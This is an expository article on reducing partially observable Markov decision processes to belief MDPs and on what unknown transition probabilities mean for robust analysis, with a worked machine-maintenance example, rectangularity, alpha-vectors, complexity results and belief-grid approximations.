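# Reducing partially observable decision processes to processes over beliefs, and what this means for robustness analysis

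## Decision processes, hidden states and worst-case models

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions with random outcomes. At each step, a decision maker observes the state of a system, picks an action and collects a reward, and the system then moves at random to its next state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces these models to the late 1940s and 1950s, when operations researchers used them mostly to manage inventories. Often the state is hidden, and the decision maker sees only signals that depend on it. A doctor, for example, sees test results rather than the disease itself. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this case.

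The standard way to solve a POMDP is to replace the hidden state with a belief, which is the probability distribution over hidden states given all past actions and signals. This turns the POMDP into an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. Computing a belief requires exact probabilities for how the system moves and how the signals arise, but robustness analysis treats those probabilities as unknown and evaluates how well a policy does if the true ones may lie anywhere in some set. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) starts from this conflict.

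### When the state is visible

An MDP has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a reward function r, an initial distribution over states and a transition kernel P. A kernel gives a probability distribution for each input. Here the input is a state s and an action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier.

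A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In full generality it may use the whole history of states and actions, and it may randomize. A stationary (or memoryless) policy uses only the current state. To compare policies one needs a single number, and the usual choice is the expected discounted return, the average over chance of

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the whole process stops after any given step. The main alternative is a finite horizon, where the decision maker adds up the rewards of a fixed number of steps.

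The best attainable return from each state, written v(s), solves the Bellman equation:

v(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. The equation has exactly one solution. It can be found by starting with any guess for v, substituting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Choosing a maximizing action in every state then gives an optimal policy, even among policies that use memory or randomize.

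Take a machine that is either sound or worn. Running a sound machine earns 1 and leaves it worn the next day with probability 0.1. Running a worn machine earns nothing and leaves it worn. A repair costs 1 and makes the machine sound by the next day. With γ = 0.9, and with the obvious policy of running the machine while it is sound and repairing it once it is worn, the equation becomes

v(sound) = 1 + 0.9 · [ 0.9 v(sound) + 0.1 v(worn) ]

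v(worn) = −1 + 0.9 v(sound)

The solution has values of about 8.35 for a sound machine and 6.51 for a worn one. Given these values, no other action is better in either state, so the obvious policy is optimal.

### When the state is hidden

Now suppose that the operator cannot see the wear, and that the accounts arrive too late to help. The operator sees only one item from each day's output, which may have a defect. A worn machine produces more defects, but a sound one produces some too.

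The POMDP keeps everything in the MDP and adds a set Z of observations and an observation kernel O, where O(z | s′, a) is the probability of observing z after action a has brought the system to state s′. The initial distribution matters more than in the MDP because it is all the decision maker knows about the state at the start. The history at step t contains the past actions and observations but not the states, and a policy assigns to each history an action or a distribution over actions.

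Bovy and colleagues use a slightly different form, in which the state fully determines the signal. This form is just as general, because one can always include the random signal in a larger state.

Memory, which was useless in the MDP, now helps a great deal. One defect is weak evidence of wear and four in a row are strong evidence, but a policy that reacts only to the latest signal has to treat the two cases alike. However, the number of possible histories grows quickly. With two actions and two signals, each history has four possible continuations at each step, so after ten steps there are over a million histories to plan for. This growth is the practical reason to use a compact summary such as the belief.

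### Sets of models and an imagined adversary

Modelers usually estimate the probabilities in a decision process from limited data or take them from a simplified theory. The resulting best guess is called the nominal model. Errors in its transition probabilities can seriously degrade the performance of a policy computed as if there were none, which is the starting point of *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002).

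A robust MDP replaces the single kernel by an ambiguity set U, which contains every model that the decision maker wants protection against. (Many papers say "uncertainty set". Iyengar keeps "uncertainty" for chance with known probabilities and "ambiguity" for probabilities that are themselves unknown, which is a useful distinction.) The decision maker then looks for the policy with the best worst case:

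max over policies π of min over P ∈ U of R(π, P)

where R(π, P) is the expected discounted return of π when the true kernel is P. This is the max-min value. It is common to describe the minimum as the move of an adversary called nature, who learns the policy and picks the most damaging model in the set. Nature is a device for stating a guarantee, and nobody has to believe that the world is hostile.

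If the machine's probability of wear can lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.2, the worst case is 0.2, and the value of a sound machine drops from 8.35 to about 6.95. The optimal policy stays the same, but the operator now knows that the average return will be at least about 6.95 for every wear probability in the interval. This assurance is only as reliable as the interval. If a statistical procedure produces sets that contain the true kernel at least 95% of the time, then the robust policy's expected return meets or exceeds its worst-case value at least 95% of the time.

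Most ambiguity sets in use are balls, meaning all models within some distance of the nominal one. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) gives fast algorithms for several kinds, including balls in the 1-norm (the sum of absolute differences) and in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an information-theoretic measure of difference. Two other distances matter for the theory of POMDPs. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, which is half the 1-norm of their difference. For example, it is 0.1 between a 10% and a 20% chance of wear. The Wasserstein distance also accounts for how different the states are from each other. It is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into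 the other, so if "sound" and "worn" are 5 units apart on some scale of wear, the same two distributions are 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 apart.

### Rectangularity

Whether a robust MDP is easy or nearly impossible to solve depends on the shape of U. The convenient shape is a product of separate sets. U is (s,a)-rectangular if it has a separate set U(s, a) of next-state distributions for each state and action, and nature may choose from each set independently. It is s-rectangular if it has a separate set U(s) for each state, so that choices in different states are independent but choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

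A small example adapted from Grand-Clément has two states, 0 and 1, and a single action. The system earns 1 each time it stays in the same state. Nature sets the probability of moving to state 0, which is λ₀ from state 0 and λ₁ from state 1. If nature can choose λ₀ and λ₁ independently between 0 and 1, the set of allowed pairs is rectangular (in both senses, since there is only one action). Nature then picks λ₀ = 0 and λ₁ = 1, so the system switches state at every step and the return is zero.

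If we require λ₀ = λ₁, the set is no longer rectangular, because a choice for one state fixes the choice for the other. Nature can force a hop out of state 0 only if the common value is 0, and out of state 1 only if it is 1, so it cannot force both if it must commit to one value. With γ = 0.9 and a start in state 0, the lowest return nature can now force is roughly 4.99.

A second two-state example separates the two kinds of rectangularity. State 1 is final. From state 0, the first action reaches state 1 with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p is the same for both. Reaching state 1 earns a reward of 1 by the first action and 2 by the second. Nature picks p between 0 and 1. This set is s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular. A decision maker who always plays the same action gets nothing in the worst case, because nature can set that action's chance of reaching state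 1 to zero. Nature cannot do this to both actions at once, so randomizing helps. Grand-Clément computes that with γ = 1/2 the best policy plays the first action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73. This policy guarantees a return of about 0.85. If nature could pick a separate probability for each action, the guarantee would fall to zero. The example is an extreme case of a pattern that Ho and colleagues describe, in which s-rectangular sets are less pessimistic but every optimal policy may have to randomize.

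For an (s,a)-rectangular set (closed, as sets in practice are) the robust Bellman equation is

v(s) = maxₐ min over p ∈ U(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

It differs from the ordinary equation only by the inner minimum. The same repeated substitution solves it, at the same rate, and some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. For an s-rectangular set the decision maker chooses a distribution q over actions, and nature answers with a joint choice for all of them:

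v(s) = max over q of min over p ∈ U(s) of Σₐ q(a) Σₛ′ p(s′ | a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

If U is also convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members, the solution is the best that any policy can guarantee, including policies with memory.

Both equations work one state at a time, so they require rectangularity, which means that nature's worst choice in one state must not restrict its choices in other states. Without this property, even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Grand-Clément also proves a converse. Among closed convex sets, only the s-rectangular ones guarantee that the solution of the robust Bellman equation equals the max-min value for all rewards, initial distributions and discount factors.

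Assuming that a set is a product may be convenient, but that is a poor reason to believe it, and Iyengar gives an example where the assumption goes badly wrong. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball, first announces whether it is green, and later reveals its color. The probabilities at both steps depend on the same unknown share of blue balls, but a rectangular set lets nature use a different share at each step. If any share is allowed, nature can choose one with no green balls for the first step and one with no blue balls for the second. Red then becomes certain, although exactly a third of the balls are red. The assumption fails even in this two-step example with no significant choices, because information about a single unknown quantity arrives in stages, as it normally does in a POMDP.

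### Static and dynamic uncertainty

The definition of a robust MDP still leaves open whether nature must use the same distribution each time the system returns to a state and the decision maker repeats an action. Under static uncertainty, nature fixes one model at the start and keeps it, whereas under dynamic uncertainty it may choose again from the set at every step. Dynamic uncertainty gives nature more options, so the worst case is at least as bad as under static uncertainty.

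In (s,a)-rectangular models with a visible state, a nature that can change its choice between visits to a state can do no more damage than one that must keep it fixed. Iyengar proved that a stationary policy has the same worst-case value against both; later authors cite the result from the journal version, Iyengar (2005). Under a memoryless policy, nature faces the same action probabilities, options and future at every visit to a state, so a distribution that does the most damage on one visit does the most damage on all of them. With a finite horizon, the number of remaining steps matters, but one then treats the same state at two different times as two states, so nature never chooses twice for the same state.

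This covers a fixed stationary policy. Grand-Clément shows that if the set is (s,a)-rectangular, stationary policies are also optimal for the max-min criterion in the static model, even among policies with memory. The best stationary policy is already optimal against one worst model, so learning that one faces this model brings no improvement. The optimal values under static and dynamic uncertainty are therefore equal too. A policy with memory can still do better if the true model is milder, because it can learn which model it faces. Iyengar may have had this in mind in remarking that stationary policies are not optimal in the static model.

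If the assumption is relaxed, the worst-case returns under static and dynamic nature can differ. In the two-state example with λ₀ = λ₁, a dynamic nature reduces the return to zero by alternating between the values 0 and 1, while a static nature can only reduce it to 4.99. The policy in this example is trivially memoryless, but the argument that the two returns are equal still fails, because the value that hurts most in one state helps in the other, and nature can therefore lower the return further by switching.

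In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the decision maker benefits from a static nature. Every second step, the decision maker chooses between two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and nature decides which is which. Nature has only these two models to choose from, so the set is s-rectangular but not convex. Against a dynamic nature, the decision maker can do no better than toss a coin each time, for a return of 2.37 at γ = 0.9. If nature is static, the decision maker needs to toss a coin only once, because the resulting reward reveals the model and every later choice is right. This raises the return to 4.29.

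Whether a static or dynamic model of uncertainty fits depends on the system. Iyengar illustrates this with routing under unknown delays. In road traffic, so much time passes before a driver returns to the same junction that conditions may well have changed, so the dynamic model is reasonable. A data network runs so fast that delays are practically constant between one visit and the next, which favors the static model. When the state is visible and the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, both models give the same optimal value, so an analyst doesn't need to choose between them. Bovy and colleagues prove that the choice can change the optimal value when the state is hidden.

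## Turning a hidden-state process into a process over beliefs

The simplest way to make a POMDP fully observed is to use the whole history of actions and observations as the state. The Bellman equation then becomes a recursion over the tree of all possible histories. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) treats this as the trivial case, which is always correct but compresses nothing and in general leaves no tractable equation. The belief is a more useful summary because many histories can lead to the same belief and the decision maker loses nothing by treating those histories alike.

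The belief MDP has beliefs as its states and keeps the POMDP's actions and discount factor. Its reward function and transition kernel are new, and both follow from P, O and r.

### Updating a belief

A belief b gives each hidden state s a probability b(s). At the start it equals the initial distribution, and the decision maker updates it after each action a and observation z. The update begins with a prediction, which uses only the transition kernel:

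b⁻(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The decision maker then multiplies each b⁻(s′) by the observation probability O(z | s′, a). These products add up to

Pr(z | b, a) = Σₛ′ O(z | s′, a) b⁻(s′)

which is the probability of observing z, as judged before the observation arrives. Dividing by it makes the numbers add up to 1 again and gives the new belief:

τ(b, a, z)(s′) = O(z | s′, a) b⁻(s′) / Pr(z | b, a)

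This is Bayes' rule, and control theorists call the recursion a filter. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024) uses "predictor" for the distribution before the new observation and "filter" for the one after it.

We reuse the machine from the previous section, with the same wear probability of 0.1, but now call its two states good and bad. An alarm replaces the inspected item. After each day's run, the alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if the machine is bad and 0.2 if it is good. The operator starts with the belief P(bad) = 0.3 and runs the machine for a day.

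- The predicted probability of bad is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.
- The alarm sounds with probability 0.37 × 0.8 + 0.63 × 0.2 = 0.422.
- After an alarm, the probability of bad is 0.37 × 0.8 / 0.422, or about 0.701.
- After silence, it is 0.37 × 0.2 / 0.578, or about 0.128.

A simpler summary, such as the number of alarms so far, would not be enough, because the order of the alarms also matters. If the operator keeps running the machine, an alarm on the first day followed by silence on the second leads to a belief of 0.405, while silence followed by an alarm leads to 0.523. Silence on the first day is weaker evidence about the machine's state on the second, since the machine may have gone bad in between.

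Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, reject the single most probable state as a summary because a good decision also depends on how uncertain the decision maker is. "Good" is the most probable state at beliefs of 0.128 and 0.405, but an inspection could be worthwhile at one and not the other.

Their example is a robot in a corridor of four cells, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and a robot that would hit a wall stays put. The robot starts with equal belief in the three ordinary cells. It moves east and does not see the goal, which changes its beliefs in cells 1, 2 and 4 to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot has seen only identical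 cells, but its moves and the absence of the goal have made it fairly sure that it is in the last one.

### Assembling the belief MDP

The reward in the belief MDP is the average of the original reward over the belief:

r̄(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) r(s, a, s′)

With the earlier rewards (1 for running a good machine, 0 for running a bad one, and −1 for a repair), running the machine when P(bad) = 0.3 earns 0.7 on average.

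That leaves the belief kernel, some authors' "filter kernel". Once the observation is in, the next belief is fixed. Beforehand it is random, because the observation is random. The probability of moving from belief b to belief b′ is therefore the total probability of the observations that lead there:

η(b′ | b, a) = Σ Pr(z | b, a), summed over all z with τ(b, a, z) = b′

If the machine is run when P(bad) = 0.3, the belief moves to 0.701 with probability 0.422 and to 0.128 with probability 0.578. A repair makes the machine good by the next day whatever its condition, so both signals then lead to P(bad) = 0, and the kernel puts all its probability on this belief. Every history that ends in a repair therefore leads to the same state of the belief MDP.

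With finitely many observations, only finitely many beliefs can follow a given belief and action. But the set of all beliefs is a continuum even with two hidden states, which is why solving the belief MDP takes so much computation.

The possible next beliefs always average out to the prediction:

Σ_z Pr(z | b, a) · τ(b, a, z)(s′) = b⁻(s′)

To see this, we can multiply the formula for τ by Pr(z | b, a), which cancels the denominator and leaves O(z | s′, a) b⁻(s′). Summing over z then gives b⁻(s′), since the probabilities of all observations in a given state add up to 1. In the example, 0.422 × 0.701 + 0.578 × 0.128 = 0.37.

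So a decision maker with the right model cannot expect an observation to move the belief in any particular direction. The quality of the sensor affects only how widely the updated beliefs spread around the predicted one. A perfect sensor would move the operator's belief from the predicted 0.37 to certainty that the machine is bad (with probability 0.37) or good (with probability 0.63), while a useless one would leave it at 0.37. The averaging property also restricts which kernels on the space of beliefs can come from a POMDP with given transition probabilities. A kernel that always moved the operator's belief from 0.3 to 0.701 could belong to some MDP, but no alarm could produce it if the chance of wear is 0.1.

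### Why the two problems have the same value

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states a strong form of the equivalence for finite sets and bounded rewards. At every history, the best return still attainable in the POMDP equals the optimal value of the belief MDP at the corresponding belief. An optimal stationary policy for the belief MDP also gives an optimal policy for the POMDP.

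The proof must first show that the recursive update produces the distribution of the hidden state given the whole history. The prediction step assumes that the action adds no information about the current state, which is correct because the decision maker chose it from the history alone, possibly at random. Kara and Yüksel remark that once we condition on past actions, the belief no longer depends on the policy that produced them. Two operators with the same model and the same record of actions and signals therefore hold the same belief, even if they planned to act differently after other signals.

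The record also has to include everything that the decision maker sees. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) includes past costs in the history because they can carry information about the hidden state. If the operator learned each evening what the machine had earned, an income of 1 would prove that the machine had been good that morning, so the income would have to count as part of the observation. This is why the example assumes that the accounts arrive too late.

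For any history h with belief b and any action a, the expected immediate reward r̄(b, a) and the probability Pr(z | b, a) of each next observation z depend on h only through b. The next belief is τ(b, a, z), so its distribution η(· | b, a) is the same for every history with belief b. The beliefs therefore form a Markov process controlled by the actions, although the observations alone generally do not.

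The rest is induction on the number of steps that remain, which is also the method of the proof in *Belief-State Engine* (2026). With no steps left, the value of every history is zero, so two histories with the same belief trivially have the same value. Suppose this also holds with n − 1 steps left, and write vₙ₋₁ for the value as a function of the belief. With n steps left, the best return from h is the maximum over actions of the expected reward now plus the discounted expected value of the longer history that results. By the previous paragraph and the induction hypothesis, this equals

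vₙ(b) = maxₐ [ r̄(b, a) + γ Σ_z Pr(z | b, a) vₙ₋₁(τ(b, a, z)) ]

The right side depends only on b, so the claim also holds with n steps left. The formula is the Bellman recursion of the belief MDP, so the two problems have the same optimal value at every finite horizon. For the infinite horizon, if the rewards are at most R in absolute value, then those earned after the first n steps change the value by at most γⁿR/(1 − γ) in either problem. This bound goes to zero as n grows, so the infinite-horizon optimal values are also equal.

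To apply a belief policy to the original process, the decision maker computes the belief from the history and takes the action the policy assigns to that belief. No policy that uses further details of the history can do better, because the maximum in the recursion covers every action at every history.

A short calculation with the machine shows that the two descriptions agree. Suppose P(bad) starts at 0.3 and rewards are not discounted. The operator runs the machine on day one, repairs it on day two if the alarm has sounded and runs it otherwise, and runs it on day three. In terms of beliefs, the expected reward on day one is 0.7. The alarm sounds with probability 0.422, in which case the repair costs 1 on day two and running the machine earns 1 on day three, for a net of 0. Without an alarm, the expected reward is 1 − 0.128 = 0.872 on day two and 0.785 on day three, because the predicted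 probability of bad has by then risen to 0.215. The total is 0.7 + 0.422 × 0 + 0.578 × (0.872 + 0.785), or about 1.658.

The same total can be calculated from the hidden states, without beliefs. The machine is good on day one with probability 0.7. It stays good and the alarm stays silent with probability 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.504, and it is still good on day three with probability 0.504 × 0.9 = 0.4536. The alarm branch again contributes nothing, so the total is 0.7 + 0.504 + 0.4536 = 1.6576.

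The proof works for any summary of the history that determines, for each action, the expected reward and the distribution of the next summary, by rules that are the same under every policy. Such a summary is called an information state, and the belief is the standard example. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* contains the corresponding theorem, that controlling the hidden process is equivalent to controlling a fully observed MDP on the information state. This generality is useful when the probabilities are uncertain, because the ordinary belief may then no longer be an information state, and one has to look for another summary that is.

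### Continuous observations and the history of the method

The finite formulas divide by the probability of the observation. If the sensor reports a temperature on a continuous scale, each exact reading may have probability zero and the division makes no sense. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky (2018), in *Partially Observable Total-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities*, set out the standard way around this. It starts from the joint probability that the next state lies in a set B and the next observation in a set C:

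J(B × C | b, a) = ∫ ∫_B O(C | s′, a) P(ds′ | s, a) b(ds)

where the outer integral runs over all current states s. Letting B be the whole state space gives the distribution of the observation alone, again written Pr(· | b, a). A general theorem on conditional probabilities then guarantees an update τ that satisfies

J(B × C | b, a) = ∫_C τ(b, a, z)(B) Pr(dz | b, a)

for all B and C. If C is the whole observation space, this is the averaging property again. The belief kernel gives the probability that the next belief lies in a set D of beliefs:

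η(D | b, a) = ∫ 1{τ(b, a, z) ∈ D} Pr(dz | b, a)

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the integral adds up the probability of all observations that lead into D, just as the finite sum did. The update is unique except on a set of observations with probability zero, and the choice of update on that set does not affect η.

Feinberg and colleagues also allow an observation before the first action. The initial belief is then random too, and the value of the POMDP at a prior is the value of the belief MDP averaged over the beliefs that the first observation can produce. According to *Optimality Conditions for Inventory Control* (2016), the reduction needs only measurable kernels and costs, which is a weak technical condition. Whether an optimal policy exists also depends on continuity.

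The finite version of this reduction dates from the 1960s. Garrido-Merchán credits Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) with the sufficiency of the belief and the recursion for its value. Smallwood and Sondik made the recursion computable in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973). They proved that with finitely many steps left, the optimal payoff is a piecewise linear, convex function of the state probabilities, and they outlined an algorithm that uses this property. Their example was also a machine in need of maintenance.

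Other authors extended the reduction to larger spaces. For countably many states, Feinberg and colleagues list Hinderer, and Sawaragi and Yoshikawa. For general (Borel) spaces, which include the real line, they list Rhenius (1974) and Yushkevich, among others. Yushkevich's short 1976 paper, *Reduction of a Markov decision model with incomplete information* (the journal transliterates the name as Yuškevič), covers general state and action spaces with a known prior distribution. The 1998 article by Kaelbling and colleagues explained the operations-research work to readers in artificial intelligence and added a new exact algorithm.

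### The known model behind the observed state

The belief MDP is "fully observed" only in the sense that the decision maker can compute the belief, which requires knowing P, O and the initial distribution. Kaelbling and colleagues assume from the outset a "complete and correct model" of how the world behaves. They concede that the reward r̄ looks strange, since the decision maker seems to receive it merely for believing that the state is good. They answer that the update uses the correct model, so the belief matches the true probabilities of the states and r̄ is the true expected reward.

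Suppose the operator puts the daily chance of wear at 0.1 and a colleague puts it at 0.2, but they agree on everything else. Both start from P(bad) = 0.3, watch the machine run for a day, and hear the alarm. Before the alarm, the operator predicts P(bad) = 0.37 and the colleague predicts 0.44. After it, their beliefs are 0.701 and 0.759. They have the same history but different beliefs, and these beliefs are states of two different belief MDPs.

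If the colleague is right, each step of the equivalence proof fails for the operator. Running the machine after the alarm earns 0.241 on average, while the operator's r̄ gives 0.299. The first day's alarm had a probability of 0.464, while the operator's kernel gave it 0.422. The averaging property fails because the operator's next belief averages 0.394 instead of the predicted 0.37. The operator's belief is also no longer a Markov state, because two histories can lead the operator to the same belief while the correct probabilities of "bad" differ, and so the chances of another alarm differ too.

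If two people disagree only about the initial distribution, further observations often bring their beliefs together. Kara and Yüksel discuss the conditions for this under the name of filter stability. For example, two operators who use the same kernels but start with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.6 both reach just under 0.04 after five days of running without an alarm. More data is less likely to resolve a disagreement about the kernels, because it affects every update. If the alarm stays silent, the belief of an operator who assumes a wear probability of 0.1 settles near 0.037, while that of a colleague who assumes 0.2 settles near 0.083.

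A small difference between models can also produce a large difference between beliefs. *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) gives an example in which the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a faulty channel reports it correctly half the time and otherwise reports 0. Someone who knows this and receives a 0 should assign probability 1/3 to state 1. A second person has the same prior, except that the lower state is 1/n, for some large n, instead of 0. For this person, a report of exactly 0 can only come from the fault, which is equally likely in either state, so the probability of state 1 stays at 1/2. As n grows, the two priors become arbitrarily close in Wasserstein distance, but the beliefs remain 1/3 and 1/2.

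If an observation occurs that has probability zero under the model, the belief update divides zero by zero, leaving the new belief undefined.

In a robust MDP, nature's choice of kernel affects the next state, but the decision maker can always see the current one. When the state is hidden, the kernel also determines the correct belief for a given history, so a decision maker who doesn't know the kernel doesn't know the current state of the belief MDP.

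## What the larger state space costs

A belief over two hidden states is a single number, such as P(bad), so the state space of the machine's belief MDP is the interval from 0 to 1. With three hidden states the beliefs fill a triangle. In general they form a simplex of dimension |S| − 1, the set of all lists of |S| nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. If the hidden state is itself continuous, such as the position of a vehicle, a belief can be any probability measure on its range, and these measures form an infinite-dimensional space. (Linear systems with Gaussian noise are the famous exception. If the initial belief is Gaussian, all later ones are too, so a mean and a covariance describe them completely.)

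The usual way to solve a finite MDP is to store one value per state, which is impossible when the states form a continuum. The finite-horizon problem can still be solved because its optimal value function has a simple shape.

### Alpha-vectors

A conditional plan consists of an action for today and, for each possible observation, a plan for the remaining days. If the hidden state today is s, the plan has a definite expected return α(s). The list of these returns, one per hidden state, is the plan's alpha-vector. Under a belief b the plan is worth Σₛ α(s) b(s), which is linear in b. The decision maker picks the best plan, so

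vₙ(b) = max over α ∈ Γₙ of Σₛ α(s) b(s)

where Γₙ holds the vectors of all n-step plans. A maximum of finitely many linear functions is piecewise linear and convex, which explains Smallwood and Sondik's result. Convexity has a practical meaning here. The possible next beliefs average out to the predicted one, and the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average, so a free observation never lowers the expected value.

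If a plan starts with action a and continues after observation z with a plan whose vector is α_z, its own vector is

α(s) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ Σ_z O(z | s′, a) α_z(s′) ]

For each action there is one vector for every way of assigning an (n − 1)-step plan to each observation, so the number of vectors grows as

|Γₙ| = |A| · |Γₙ₋₁|^|Z|

With two actions and two observations, the number of vectors grows from 2 for one step to 8 for two, 128 for three, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five.

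Most of these plans are useless, and an algorithm can prune any vector that is not the best at some belief. For the machine, without discounting, only two of the 128 three-day plans survive. Running throughout earns 2.71 on average if the machine starts good and nothing if it starts bad, while repairing first and then running earns 0.9 in either case. Repairing is better once P(bad) exceeds 0.668. Of the 32,768 four-day plans, three survive:

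| Plan | Return if good | Return if bad | Best when P(bad) is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all four days | 3.439 | 0 | below 0.261 |
| Run one day. After silence, run the other three. After an alarm, repair, then run two | 3.185 | 0.72 | 0.261 to 0.598 |
| Repair, then run three days | 1.71 | 1.71 | above 0.598 |

The alarm affects the decision only in the middle range, and only once there are four days left.

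With an infinite horizon, the optimal discounted value is still convex, but it may have infinitely many linear pieces. One can approximate it by stopping after a finite number of steps. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, an error of at most 0.1 requires 44 steps. Without pruning, computing the 44-step value generates 2 to the power of about 17.6 trillion vectors.

### Hardness when the model is known

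Pruning works well for the machine, but there are strong reasons to think that no method works well for every POMDP. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) studied finite POMDPs with known probabilities and a horizon no longer than the number of hidden states. They proved that deciding whether some policy keeps the expected total cost at or below a given level is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input size, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and most complexity theorists expect them to need more than polynomial time. The same question can be answered in polynomial time for a finite MDP, where the state is visible. Robust POMDPs are at least as hard as ordinary ones, because an ordinary POMDP is a robust POMDP whose ambiguity set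 contains only one model.

For infinite horizons, the planning problem is undecidable. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Related Stochastic Optimization Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some plan reaches a goal with probability above a given threshold when the planner may act for as long as necessary. This holds even if the planner observes nothing. A plan is then just a string of actions, and the question becomes whether a probabilistic automaton accepts some string with probability above the threshold, which was already known to be undecidable.

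They also proved that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy's infinite-horizon discounted return exceeds a threshold. This theorem rules out exact answers for discounted problems but not approximate ones, so it is consistent with the 44-step calculation, which approximates the discounted value of any finite POMDP. If the optimal value equals the threshold, no approximation, however accurate, can settle whether the value exceeds it. In the goal-reaching problem, which has no discounting, even approximation is impossible in general.

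### When the belief kernel is continuous

An approximation on a continuous space works only if nearby beliefs lead to similar futures. We can make this precise using weak convergence. Distributions converge weakly to a limit if the average of every bounded continuous function converges to its average under the limit. For example, a point mass at 1/k converges weakly to a point mass at 0 as k grows, although the total variation distance between the two stays at 1. The belief kernel η is weak Feller if η(· | bₖ, aₖ) converges weakly to η(· | b, a) whenever the beliefs bₖ converge weakly to b and the actions aₖ converge to a.

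Kara and Yüksel show in their 2024 survey that every discounted problem has an optimal policy and a continuous value function if the kernel has this property, the rewards are bounded and continuous, and the action set is compact (for a set of real numbers, closed and bounded). Feinberg and colleagues also allow some unbounded costs and non-compact action sets, and prove that value iteration, the repeated substitution used for finite MDPs, still converges to the optimal value.

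Finite POMDPs always have a weak Feller belief kernel, even though the belief update can be discontinuous. Suppose the machine never wears out and the alarm never sounds when the machine is good. Then an alarm raises any positive P(bad), however small, to 1. But the probability of an alarm goes to 0 as P(bad) does, so the distribution of the next belief still changes continuously.

For continuous models, the literature has two main sets of sufficient conditions:

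- Feinberg and colleagues require the transition kernel to be weakly continuous in the state and action, and the observation kernel to be continuous in total variation.
- Kara, Saldi and Yüksel (2018), in *Weak Feller Property of Non-linear Filters*, require the transition kernel to be continuous in total variation and the observation kernel not to depend on the action. They assume nothing else about the sensor.

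Noise with a continuous density is enough to provide the total variation continuity in either case. If the sensor reports a continuous function of the state plus such noise, the system's motion only has to be continuous and may be deterministic. If the noise is in the motion instead, the sensor can be almost anything. Kara and colleagues consider the second case important in practice because sensor noise is often hard to model.

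An example that Huizhen Yu gave to Feinberg and colleagues shows that a weakly continuous observation kernel does not guarantee that the distribution of the next belief varies continuously with the action. The hidden state is 1 or 2 and never changes. The decision maker picks a number a between 0 and 1. In state 1 the observation is always 0, and in state 2 it is uniformly distributed between 0 and a. As a shrinks to 0, the uniform distribution converges weakly to a point mass at 0, so the observation kernel is weakly continuous. But if the decision maker starts with equal belief in the two states, any positive a reveals the state with certainty, while a = 0 leaves the belief at 1/2.

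Such a jump can leave a problem without an optimal policy. Suppose that choosing a costs a, and that naming the state correctly one step later earns 1, with γ = 0.9. A positive a gives a return of 0.9 − a, and a = 0 gives only 0.45. The decision maker can get as close to 0.9 as desired but cannot reach it. The transition kernel in this example is as continuous as possible, so the example also explains why Kara and colleagues exclude sensors that depend on the action. (They note a later generalization that allows such sensors if the dependence is continuous in total variation.)

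### A grid of beliefs

The most direct way to get back to a finite problem is to round beliefs. For finitely many hidden states, *Finite Model Approximations for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes with Discounted Cost* (Saldi, Yüksel and Linder, 2017) uses the grid of all beliefs whose entries are multiples of 1/m. One computes the possible next beliefs from each grid point and rounds each to the nearest grid point, which gives a finite MDP. To apply the resulting policy, the decision maker keeps updating the exact belief and takes the action assigned to the nearest grid point.

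With m = 10, running the machine at P(bad) = 0.3 moves the belief to 0.7 with probability 0.422 and to 0.1 with probability 0.578. Without rounding, these beliefs would be 0.701 and 0.128. The rounded beliefs average 0.353 rather than the predicted 0.37. The finite model is still an ordinary MDP, but its kernel lacks the averaging property that every belief kernel must have.

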